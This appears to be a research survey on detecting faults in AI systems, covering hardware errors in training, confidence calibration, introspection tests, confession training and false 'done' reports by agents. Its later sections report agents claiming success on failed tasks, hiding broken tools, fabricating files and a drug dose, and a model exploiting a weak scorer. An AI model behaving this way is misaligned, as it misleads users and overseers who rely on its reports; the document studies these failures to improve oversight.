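A model can have different weights and still perform as well. The team also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral 7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most models trained on defective machines were about as accurate as those trained on healthy ones, and their answers differed no more than reshuffling the training data would have caused. In these cases the normal loss accurately reflected the model's quality, even though the hardware was faulty.

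On one set of questions, however, several machines produced sudden spikes in the loss. Most of these runs recovered. On one machine the spike came near the end of training, and the finished model got every question wrong, compared with 91% accuracy on a healthy machine. Another machine made errors consistently but never produced a spike in pretraining or fine-tuning.

In a follow-up, three of the four researchers trained models on 12 defective machines, varying the training settings. At a low learning rate, which keeps each update small, the worst final loss was only 0.17% above the healthy one. At ten times that rate, five machines produced final losses more than 0.5% worse, and one run diverged, meaning its loss got out of control. Engineers might well choose the higher rate, because it gave the best result on healthy hardware. A loss curve that shows no problem could therefore be due to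 a low learning rate rather than sound hardware.

The size of the model also mattered. One machine trained the standard model without error but produced invalid numbers when training a model with much wider layers. Skipping every step in which an invalid number appeared did not stop the run from diverging. The check for invalid numbers had detected a real problem, but removing those steps did not remove all the damage.

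Ma and colleagues also tried a built-in check on matrix multiplication, which calculates the sum of each row of the result in a second way and compares the two sums. The check frequently flagged errors on only one of the 15 defective machines. It may have missed errors that were too small to distinguish from normal rounding or that occurred outside matrix multiplication. Running the check also left the chips less busy, which may have made errors rarer.

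### How long the loss takes to react

At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues directly changed 10% of the values in two training runs, by 1% in one and by 10% in the other. At first, the loss differed from that of an unaltered run by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. In a separate test, an ordinary change, moving a job from 64 GPUs to 128, affected the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

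The team also recorded intermediate results on defective GPUs and found that the first error appeared well before any difference in the loss. By the time the loss spikes, some earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the model) may therefore already contain corrupted weights, and engineers can't tell from the loss which ones are safe to restart from.

### When measurement changes the error rate

Recording more of the calculation to catch errors sooner can also make them less frequent. When Zheng and colleagues added heavy monitoring to two defective GPUs, both made errors less often, probably because the extra work changed the timing of operations on the chip. The monitoring also caused invalid numbers that had not appeared before.

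Ma and colleagues also found that one of their machines rarely made errors when they compared results after every block of calculations. When they synchronised the machines only once per step, its gradient was wrong at every step. They suspect that frequent comparisons kept the chips less busy, which made errors less likely. An engineer who closely inspects a suspect machine could therefore measure a lower error rate than the machine has in normal use.

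### How realistic the faults are

Injection experiments can't show how common hardware errors are, because the researchers choose the rate. Altenbernd and colleagues used higher rates than companies report for large clusters and describe their experiments as stress tests. Ma and colleagues used machines with real defects, but only ones that had failed the provider's tests. This excluded machines with defects that those tests miss, which are the machines where operators most need another diagnostic.

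It is also unclear how closely injected errors resemble real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated the circuits of a data-centre GPU and fixed individual signals at 0 or 1 to imitate physical defects. This produced about 600 million wrong values. Half were zeros, and 1% were infinite or invalid. Among the rest, fewer than 40% had a single flipped bit, and exponent bits were the least likely to flip. The most damaging errors in Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments were single flips of exponent bits, so such errors may be relatively uncommon in practice.

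An alarm for invalid numbers could catch more than 1% of defects, because one defect can corrupt thousands of values and a wrong but valid number can lead to an invalid one later in the calculation. The figures come from short arithmetic programs in a simulator, so they may not match those for a full training run.

The injected errors may also occur in unrealistic places. Altenbernd and colleagues injected errors only into matrix multiplications, but in ByteDance's survey of 23 defective GPUs, engineers first detected the error in a matrix multiplication in only about 17% of cases.

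Tyagi and colleagues tried to make injection more realistic by taking error patterns from simulated circuits of Nvidia's H100 GPU. In 7,664 training runs, they found that models withstand infrequent errors. But for some parts of the chip and some number formats, even a moderate error rate could make training diverge. They allowed only one defect per run, so their results don't show what happens when several machines in a cluster become faulty at once.

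## Experiments on what models report about themselves

A model in use can report on itself to its operators by attaching a confidence level to each answer and by responding to questions about its own condition. To check whether these reports are accurate, researchers compare them with something they know independently, such as the correct answers to a test or a change they have made inside the model.

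### Calibration error

The usual measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, such as all those between 80% and 90%. For each group, they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. They then average these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

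ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here N is the total number of answers and nₘ is the number in group m.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all at 90% confidence. If 900 are right, the calibration error is zero. If only 600 are right, the error is 0.30, but the average confidence is still 90%. A chart of average confidence would show a flat line while the number of wrong answers quadrupled from 100 to 400. The calibration error would reveal the problem, but calculating it requires knowing which answers are right.

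Comparing average confidence with overall accuracy isn't enough either. If a model gives 500 answers at 60% confidence and gets 40% of them right, and gives another 500 at 80% confidence and gets them all right, its average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, but its calibration error is 0.20.

### Confidence on harder questions

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compares methods for estimating uncertainty on data that differ from the training data. Later researchers cite it as evidence that classifiers calibrated on one kind of data are seldom calibrated on another.

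Language models also tend to be overconfident when questions get harder. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of questions to 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%, and mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easier for them.

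Question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers built one in which only the difficulty changed. They told the model a person's sex and minimum age and asked it to guess the age at which the person would die. They also asked for the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and compared the answers with actual probabilities from US life tables. The model's confidence rose as the range widened, but by less than the actual probability did. For a guess within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. For a guess within 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

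The models differed widely in how well their confidence adjusted to difficulty. The table's last column shows how many percentage points overconfidence rose for each point the best achievable score fell. A value of 0 means confidence adjusted fully, and 1 means it hardly adjusted.

| Model | Average confidence | Average probability of being right | Calibration error | Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty |
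|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

All five models were about equally good at the task. But if the questions became 30 points harder, Claude Haiku 3's average confidence would stay about the same, while DeepSeek-R1's would fall by nearly 30 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Across the five reasoning models in the study, the correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability of being right averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other six models.

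This is good evidence that a model's confidence can fall as its error rate rises, but only when the input shows the reason for the rise. In this test, the difficulty was clear from the question, since guessing within one year is obviously harder than guessing within 20. A hardware fault would leave the question unchanged and give the model no such reason to lower its confidence. The life tables may also have been in the models' training data.

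Newer models don't necessarily do better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A model that states 90% confidence scores 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time and 0.33 if it is right only 60% of the time, which is worse than the 0.25 it would score by stating 50% every time. In the benchmark, several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its odds of being right. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Two models beat the human tester, and larger models and longer reasoning generally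 helped.

Small models can be much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Their average confidence can hardly change, so it is useless for tracking a rising error rate.

### What stated confidence leaves out

Some of this overconfidence may come from training. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to describe themselves consistently, cites studies that found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can make calibration worse. Michael and colleagues suggest that one reason is that people who rate answers may prefer those that sound sure.

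A model's internal calculations often contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for two patterns in these calculations, one that tracked whether the answer was right and one that tracked the confidence the model would state. The accuracy pattern was well calibrated but almost unrelated to the confidence pattern, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean they pointed the same way). Adjusting the model's stated confidence to match its internal estimate of accuracy improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

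Training can also improve what a model reports about its own confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model that had mostly been confident in its wrong answers became uncertain about them after calibration training, and it reasoned just as accurately. On the hardest question set, the training nearly eliminated very confident errors, but some moderately confident ones remained.

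Another option is to ignore the model's stated confidence and use the probabilities it computes for each word, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that a measure based on these probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence does. Michael and colleagues found that, for three models, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than the probabilities were. These findings could both hold, because well-calibrated confidence may still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Michael and colleagues' result is also hard to interpret because the models had often already named an answer in their written reasoning, which biases the probabilities that follow.

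These methods use signals from the same model whose answers are in doubt. A fault that changes the answers could change the signals too, and none of these studies tested whether it does.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

If a model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its expected accuracy, so an operator could estimate accuracy without knowing any right answers. But calibration tends to break down on unfamiliar inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method that doesn't need the confidence figures to be calibrated. It has three steps:

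1. Test the model on questions with known answers. Suppose it gets 900 out of 1,000 right.
2. Find the confidence level that 100 of the 1,000 answers fall below, so that the number of low-confidence answers equals the number of wrong ones. Suppose this is 70%.
3. Collect the model's answers to new questions and count how many fall below 70%. If 250 out of 1,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

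The method's estimate is correct if 250 answers are wrong, even if they aren't the 250 low-confidence ones. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods in tests on image and text classifiers, with changes such as corrupted images and new groups of subjects.

The estimate would fail in the example of the 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, because it wouldn't change if accuracy fell to 60% and the confidence figures stayed the same. It relies on a stable relationship between low confidence and error, just as estimating faults from alarms relies on stable coverage.

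Garg and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can work for every change in the data, because two situations can have the same model inputs and outputs but different right answers.

For example, a simple spam filter might mark every message that contains a link as spam. In a labelled sample of 1,000 messages, 500 are spam, and 450 of those contain a link. Of the 500 ordinary messages, 150 contain a link. The filter is therefore right about 450 spam messages and 350 ordinary ones, an accuracy of 80%.

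A month later, 780 out of 1,000 new messages contain a link, and nobody has labelled them. The filter's accuracy depends on why links have become more common:

| What has stayed the same | Spam messages | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of spam and 30% of ordinary messages contain a link | 800 | 860 |
| 75% of messages with a link and 12.5% of those without one are spam | about 613 | about 778 |

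In one case the filter's accuracy has risen from 80% to 86%, and in the other it has fallen slightly. The filter receives the same messages and gives the same output in both cases, so no analysis of the inputs, outputs or confidence can distinguish them. The accuracy could also be far outside this range. If a popular newsletter accounts for most of the new links, the filter could be wrong about most messages.

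The table's first row assumes what statisticians call label shift, where the mix of categories changes but each category looks the same as before. The second row assumes covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but each answer is as likely as before to be right for a given input. Covariate shift also requires the labelled sample to include every kind of input that now occurs. Under either assumption, an operator can calculate the new accuracy by reweighting the labelled examples. Under covariate shift, for example, messages with links are 1.3 times as common as before (780 instead of 600), so each error on such a message counts as 1.3 errors.

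Both assumptions also require the model to stay the same. They may suit a sound model that faces a new mix of questions. If a fault has changed the model, the labelled test shows how it behaved before the fault, and the weights can't correct for that.

### Changing a model's activations and asking about it

An operator can also ask the model whether anything is wrong. The answer is hard to interpret, because a model trained on text in which people describe their thoughts can imitate those descriptions without examining its internal state.

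Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its answers changed too. He worked at Anthropic with the company's Claude models. As a model processes text, each of its layers passes on a long list of numbers, called activations. To find the activations for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded those that followed the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference, v, to the activations h in one layer while the model answered a different question:

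h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one. He counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injection before mentioning the word, and then identified the word correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. None of Anthropic's released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The same injections did not make Claude Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. These results are evidence that some reports depend on the model's internal state.

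Several results make the method less promising as a diagnostic. The model usually missed weak injections. Strong ones could make it write about the injected word without reporting anything odd, and still stronger ones often produced garbled text. Its reports were therefore useful only for disturbances of moderate size. Hardware errors are probably more like random numbers than like concepts, and when Lindsey injected random numbers, the model reported them in only 9 out of 100 trials. The random numbers also had to be larger than the injected concepts to have any effect.

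The wording of the question also mattered. An operator who doesn't know what has gone wrong would ask something general, such as whether the model is experiencing anything unusual. When asked this, Claude Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested any awareness of it.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that point, it accepted the word as intended. The model's reports about what it intended seem to depend partly on its earlier activations, so a fault that corrupts those activations could both produce a wrong answer and lead the model to report that answer as intended.

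### Replications and criticism

Other researchers have repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 concepts and found that Google's Gemma 3 27B reported 10.8% of injections at one strength, with no false alarms. The researchers then removed the model's trained tendency to refuse requests, which they suspected also led it to deny having internal states. Detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. Separately, training one small set of added values raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in the training, without increasing false alarms.

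The paper also traced how Gemma arrives at its answer. Some components respond to many kinds of disturbance, and others promote "no" as the default answer. Gemma says "yes" only if the first group suppresses the second strongly enough. Before developers trained it to be an assistant, Gemma lacked this mechanism and said "yes" about 40% of the time with or without an injection.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts on two larger models. The table compares the results of all three studies. Its last column uses the earlier formula for how a pass changes the odds of a fault, counting "no" as a pass.

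| Model and conditions | Injections reported | False alarms | A "no" multiplies the odds of an injection by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, told about injections | About 20% | 0 of 100 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, asked about anything unusual | 42% | 20% | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer | 53.9% | 0 of 30 | 0.46 |
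| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 0 of 50 | 0.68 |

The detection rates aren't strictly comparable, because the 20% for Claude Opus 4.1 counts only trials in which it also named the right concept, and the figures for Qwen and Llama exclude incoherent answers. Even so, the table shows that a "no" is weak evidence of a normal state. A "yes" is much stronger evidence when the question explains what to look for, although a true false-alarm rate of several per cent could plausibly produce no false alarms in 30 trials.

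Lederman and Mahowald also found that the models could often report that a concept had been injected but not identify which one. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. An operator could perhaps treat such a report as a sign that something is wrong, but shouldn't rely on the model's explanation of what went wrong.

Some of the "yes" answers may not reflect detection. When asked questions in a similar style during an injection, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the real question at the same settings, so Lederman and Mahowald still concluded that the model detected something. At many other layers, however, Qwen was just as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself.

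When the models wrongly answered "no", their middle layers had often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as they did without an injection, but later layers then suppressed the signal. As with stated confidence, the model contained information that didn't reach its answer.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that these experiments show a model monitoring itself. They added trials that left the activations untouched but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported these prompts as injections. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models failed to tell the two kinds of trial apart. Their success on the original test could therefore come from a general sensitivity to anything odd.

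The same paper re-examined experiments in which a model predicts categories that researchers have derived from its own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input text matched or beat the model, so the model could have inferred the categories from the text instead of observing its own state.

A general sensitivity to odd conditions might still be useful for monitoring, whether or not it counts as introspection. But users send strange prompts all the time, and a monitor that can't distinguish these from internal faults would raise many false alarms. The laboratory trials with ordinary prompts would not have revealed this problem.

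### Asking degraded models about their condition

An injected concept lasts for one conversation, but many faults persist. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) tested a lasting change, quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. They reduced the weights of four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters from 16 bits to 8 or 4. They asked each version, in 240 different wordings, whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantized and how many bits its weights used.

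The 8-bit versions gave much the same answers as the originals. Some 4-bit versions reported quantization more often, but the results varied so much between quantization methods that the researchers attribute the change to generally worse performance. Showing the models text they had written themselves didn't help.

The information that the models failed to report was present in their activations. A simple classifier that read the activations could tell the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions apart with nearly 100% accuracy in the early and middle layers. Its accuracy dropped in the final third of the layers but stayed above 80%. A similar classifier given only the models' written answers was right less than 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

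The team then trained a small add-on to report the number of bits. It reached 100% accuracy on the quantization method used in training. On other methods, it reported every 8-bit model as a 16-bit one, falsely indicating that nothing was wrong. Adding a second method to the training didn't solve the problem. When the researchers asked about anomalies in general, the trained models answered "abnormal" more often for the degraded versions, but also for the originals. The add-on had learned to recognise particular changes, much as a hardware self-test finds only the faults its designers chose inputs to detect.

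A model's failure to mention that it has been quantized isn't necessarily a serious omission, because operators quantize models deliberately and an 8-bit model may work almost as well as the original. The models might also have done better with step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers switched off.

A model may do better if it can examine its weights with software tools. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters found and repaired severe damage in a copy of itself. Three smaller models from the same family, with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, did not. The 4-billion-parameter model placed the fault six layers too late, after mistaking an overflow in its own statistics for a fault in the copy. Each model had only one session, so it's hard to know how repeatable the success was. The larger model also got its information by measuring the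 copy, which is closer to inspecting a machine than to introspection.

Models seem better at describing habits they have learned. Lederman and Mahowald cite an experiment in which models trained to make risky choices could describe this tendency when asked. Singh and colleagues discuss another in which models learned randomly chosen weightings for the factors in a decision and then reported those weightings accurately. These models may have stored a fact about themselves during training instead of observing their own calculations, and corrupted model weights would not supply such a fact.

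### Training a model to confess

A model may also have evidence of an error in its own work and not mention it. OpenAI tried to make such errors more visible by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer (*How confessions can keep language models honest*, 2025). The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties.

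The training rewards the main answer and the confession separately. One evaluation scores the answer on qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, while another model scores the confession only on honesty. The confession does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task is not penalized for admitting it.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

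OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. Because that total includes cases in which the model followed its instructions, the figure doesn't show what share of violations it confessed to. The model would have confessed to about 91% of violations if it broke its instructions in half of all cases, but only about 56% if it broke them in 10%.

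A further experiment showed that confessions can become more reliable while the main answers get worse. OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to score both. The tested model increasingly exploited the scorer's weaknesses in its main answers, but its confessions became more honest and eventually disclosed nearly every violation. Confessions also remained effective when the model wrote its answer without visible reasoning.

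These results come from the company that developed the method, which calls it a proof of concept and used relatively little training data. A confession also doesn't prevent the error it reports. The scoring model usually has no ground truth to check a confession against, so it rates how complete and well supported the account is, on the theory that an honest account is easier to support than an invented one.

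Almost all the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confession training therefore seems better suited to deliberate misreporting than to honest misses. It might, for instance, reduce false claims that a task is done when the model has evidence that it isn't. It can't reveal a hardware fault that changes a calculation without leaving a trace the model can recognise.

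## Experiments that compare agents' completion reports with the record

An agent's work on bookings, files or accounts leaves a record, so its reports are easier to check than a model's confessions. If an agent tells a customer it refunded $686 to their card, but the payments database has no record of the refund, the report is a false success.

### Using a database as ground truth

tau2-bench is a collection of simulated customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, returning a purchase or fixing a phone. A program plays the customer, and the agent acts through tools that read or change the simulated environment. When the conversation ends, the benchmark compares the state of that environment with the state the task required. What the agent said has no effect on the result.

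In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) collected 9,876 of these runs, using models from eight families. Of these, 1,730 (17.5%) failed. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I'm unable to" as an admission of failure. Messages with both or neither were ambiguous. In a sample of 200 failures, human labels agreed with this sorting 91.5% of the time.

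| Tasks | Failed runs | False success | Admitted failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, but in its false successes it reasoned that the action should have worked and didn't check whether it had.

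False success may be rare in telecom because the simulated customer can also check the state, and can tell the agent that the phone still doesn't work before the agent closes the case. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain where the customer could check and it had just 15 false successes.

A version of the telecom tasks without a customer gives it some support. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a run in which a model declared the task done although the connection speed was 27.5 megabits per second and the task required at least 200. In this version, one model ended 63 of 114 tasks without meeting the goal. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because removing the customer also changes how the agent has to do the work.

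Advani's second benchmark, AppWorld, tests agents on personal apps for email, payments and music. At the end of a run, the agent writes "success" or "fail" in a database field, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Agents of two of the four designs wrote "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs that had such a report. The other two designs wrote "success" in all 2,602 runs in which they reported anything, whatever the outcome. The models were older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

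Treated as a diagnostic, the AppWorld report has a coverage, or share of failures detected, that can be calculated from Advani's counts. The two designs reported "fail" in 454 runs, all of which had failed, and "success" in 2,014 runs, of which 1,425 had failed. The report therefore detected 24% of failures and raised no false alarms. About 71% of the success reports were false, partly because coverage was low and partly because three-quarters of the runs failed.

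### What happens to "done" reports when more runs fail

Suppose an agent reports "done" after every successful run and after 36% of failed runs, the share observed in tau2-bench. At the observed failure rate of 17.5%, 1,000 runs produce 825 true reports of "done" and 62 false ones, so 7% of the reports are false. If the failure rate rises to 50%, they produce 500 true reports and 178 false ones, so 26% are false.

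An operator who counted only "done" reports would still see a warning, because the total would fall from 887 to 678. That is a drop of 21 percentage points, while the actual success rate fell by 32.5 points. The size of the drop in "done" reports depends on the share of failed runs that end with "done". The table applies several values of that share to the same two failure rates.

| Share of failed runs that report "done" | "Done" reports at 17.5% failure | Share of these that are false | "Done" reports at 50% failure | Share of these that are false |
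|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (GPT-5.2) | 85% | 3% | 57% | 12% |
| 36% (average) | 89% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) | 96% | 14% | 90% | 44% |
| 100% | 100% | 17.5% | 100% | 50% |

At 79%, the reported success rate falls by only about 7 points when the failure rate nearly triples. At 100%, it doesn't move.

In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had language models control a simulated robot in a two-room household and compared the robot's reports with the state of the simulator. DeepSeek V3.1 put objects on a shelf correctly in all 311 trials. On the harder task of swapping two objects, its success rate dropped to 75.5%, but it still reported success every time. The robot saved these reports as memories for later trials, and the researchers suspect that falsely labelled memories are one reason memory didn't reliably improve performance. They had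 compressed DeepSeek's weights to 2 bits, so the full model might have done better.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested browser agents on web tasks made harder by interfering with the pages. Four of six text-based agents ended at least 99% of their runs on these tasks with the action that signals completion, although 54–85% of those runs had failed. Two Claude models used that action in only about 65% of runs, but more than half of the runs they marked as complete had failed.

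Agents sometimes admit a larger share of their failures when tasks are harder. In AppWorld, they reported 88% of their failures as successes on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. If that pattern held in a deployed service, the count of "done" reports would fall faster than the table suggests. It might not hold if a fault in the system caused the failures, since the task would look no harder to the agent than before.

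The calculation also assumes that agents report success when they succeed. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that write code to control robots, supports this assumption. In three setups, the agents claimed success in 54 of 55, 36 of 37 and 30 of 34 successful attempts.

### Finding false successes in transcripts

Companies often monitor agents by having a second language model read the transcript and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges and measured their AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

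The best score by any judge on tau2-bench was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. The same model scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions. Telling the judges to check a list of criteria or work through the conversation turn by turn didn't help much.

The judges seem to have relied on how the agent described the outcome. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent admitted failure than when it confidently claimed success, whatever had actually happened. False successes contain the kind of confident claim that the judges found convincing.

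Judges did no better on AppWorld, where they saw a list of the agent's calls to the apps but no closing message. The best score was 0.54. Judges tended to treat a long list as a sign of success, even when the agent had only read data. These results may not apply to newer judges, because all five models date from 2025 or earlier. The AppWorld test was also hard, since a list of calls may not contain enough information to judge the outcome.

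A much simpler program uses the frequency of words and word pairs in the transcript to tell false successes from real ones. It scored 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks it hadn't seen in training. When Advani set it to flag 10% of runs for human review, it caught 72% of false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms.

Of 1,000 runs that are either real or false successes, about 70 are false at the observed failure rate. The classifier flags 100 runs, including about 50 of the false successes, so about 20 remain among the other 900. False reports therefore make up about 2% of the unflagged runs, compared with 7% of all 1,000. If half of all runs failed and the classifier performed as well as before, about 10% of unflagged reports would be false.

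Advani reports that the best judge caught only 13% of false successes at the same flag rate. That comparison exaggerates the difference between the judge and the classifier, because the published percentages imply that false successes made up about 45% of the judge's test set and 7% of the classifier's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect detector that flags 10% of runs can catch only 22% of them. The AUROC figures are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on how common false successes are.

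The classifier's score may also be somewhat too high. Advani chose the false successes by looking for phrases such as "has been processed", but did not require real successes to contain them, so the classifier could have learned to recognise those phrases. In an easier test, it scored 0.92 without the closing message and 0.93 with that message alone, so it must also have used other information. On AppWorld, a similar classifier scored 0.95, but it only had to separate false successes from admitted failures, which an operator could do by reading the status field.

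Performance also dropped in unfamiliar conditions. A classifier trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, scored at most about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised this to about 0.8. An operator can't assume the classifier will keep its coverage when the causes of failure change.

### Breaking an agent's tools

Advani studied failures that occurred naturally. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead introduced a known problem, such as a disabled tool or a missing file, into each of 200 tasks and recorded whether the agent disclosed it. The table shows the results for 11 models.

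| Problem | What counted as non-disclosure | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answering without mentioning it | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the needed information | Answering without mentioning it | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Using the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There is no download tool | Not mentioning the failed download | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
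| The file to download doesn't exist | Not mentioning the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

When the requested file didn't exist, the models invented one and saved it in 45% of cases on average, and sometimes then analysed it as if it were real. GPT-5 often wrote a substitute file too, but it labelled the contents as synthetic, which the researchers counted as honest.

Many of these cases are hard to explain as honest oversights. In one log, the agent's search for a drug dose returned "Dose found: None". That result was in the text the model was working from, but the agent still gave the user a specific dose. Guo and colleagues call the behaviour deception, but their definition requires only that the final report imply more success than the record supports, not that the agent intend to deceive.

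The wording of the request greatly affected how often models disclosed problems. In further tests on three models, many tasks required the answer in a fixed format, such as one of several options. Removing that requirement reduced non-disclosure from 87.5% to 47.5% for one model, 95% to 72.5% for another and 87.5% to 52.5% for the third. Companies often require a fixed format so that other software can read the answer, but if the format has no place to report a problem, operators may miss the failures they most need to know about. Telling the models not to guess and to report anomalies also helped, though they still failed to disclose the problem in 25–50% of cases.

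GPT-5 judged whether each answer disclosed the problem. Advani's results are a reason to be cautious about model judges, but checking whether an answer mentions a failed download is much easier than working out whether a task succeeded.

Agents are less likely to report a fault that produces no error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) separates these quiet faults from those that do produce one. Its quiet faults include changing a number by 20–60% while the tool appears to work normally. In the browser study, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged confirmation and ended the run without checking the order's status. This was a false success, but the forged confirmation had misinformed the model.

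*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested nine kinds of fault and found that agents typically go wrong by accepting faulty data when they first receive it, before they retry anything. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that a later tool result may contradict an injected fault in one run, while nothing contradicts the same fault in another. A count of undisclosed faults therefore mixes cases where the agent had evidence of a problem with cases where it had none.

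### Reports of progress during a task

Many agent frameworks use the model's own signals to decide whether to continue or stop. Wang and colleagues tested such signals by adding one instruction to tau2-bench, which required the agent to end every message with a tag for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. They found the true stage by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment.

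On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 tagged their stage correctly at least 90% of the time before they acted and nearly 90% of the time after they finished, but only 6–12% of the time in between. For the five models that were least accurate mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong tags were for an earlier stage, and the rest marked the task complete too soon. Most of these errors therefore understated progress, which fits Advani's finding that false success is rare in telecom.

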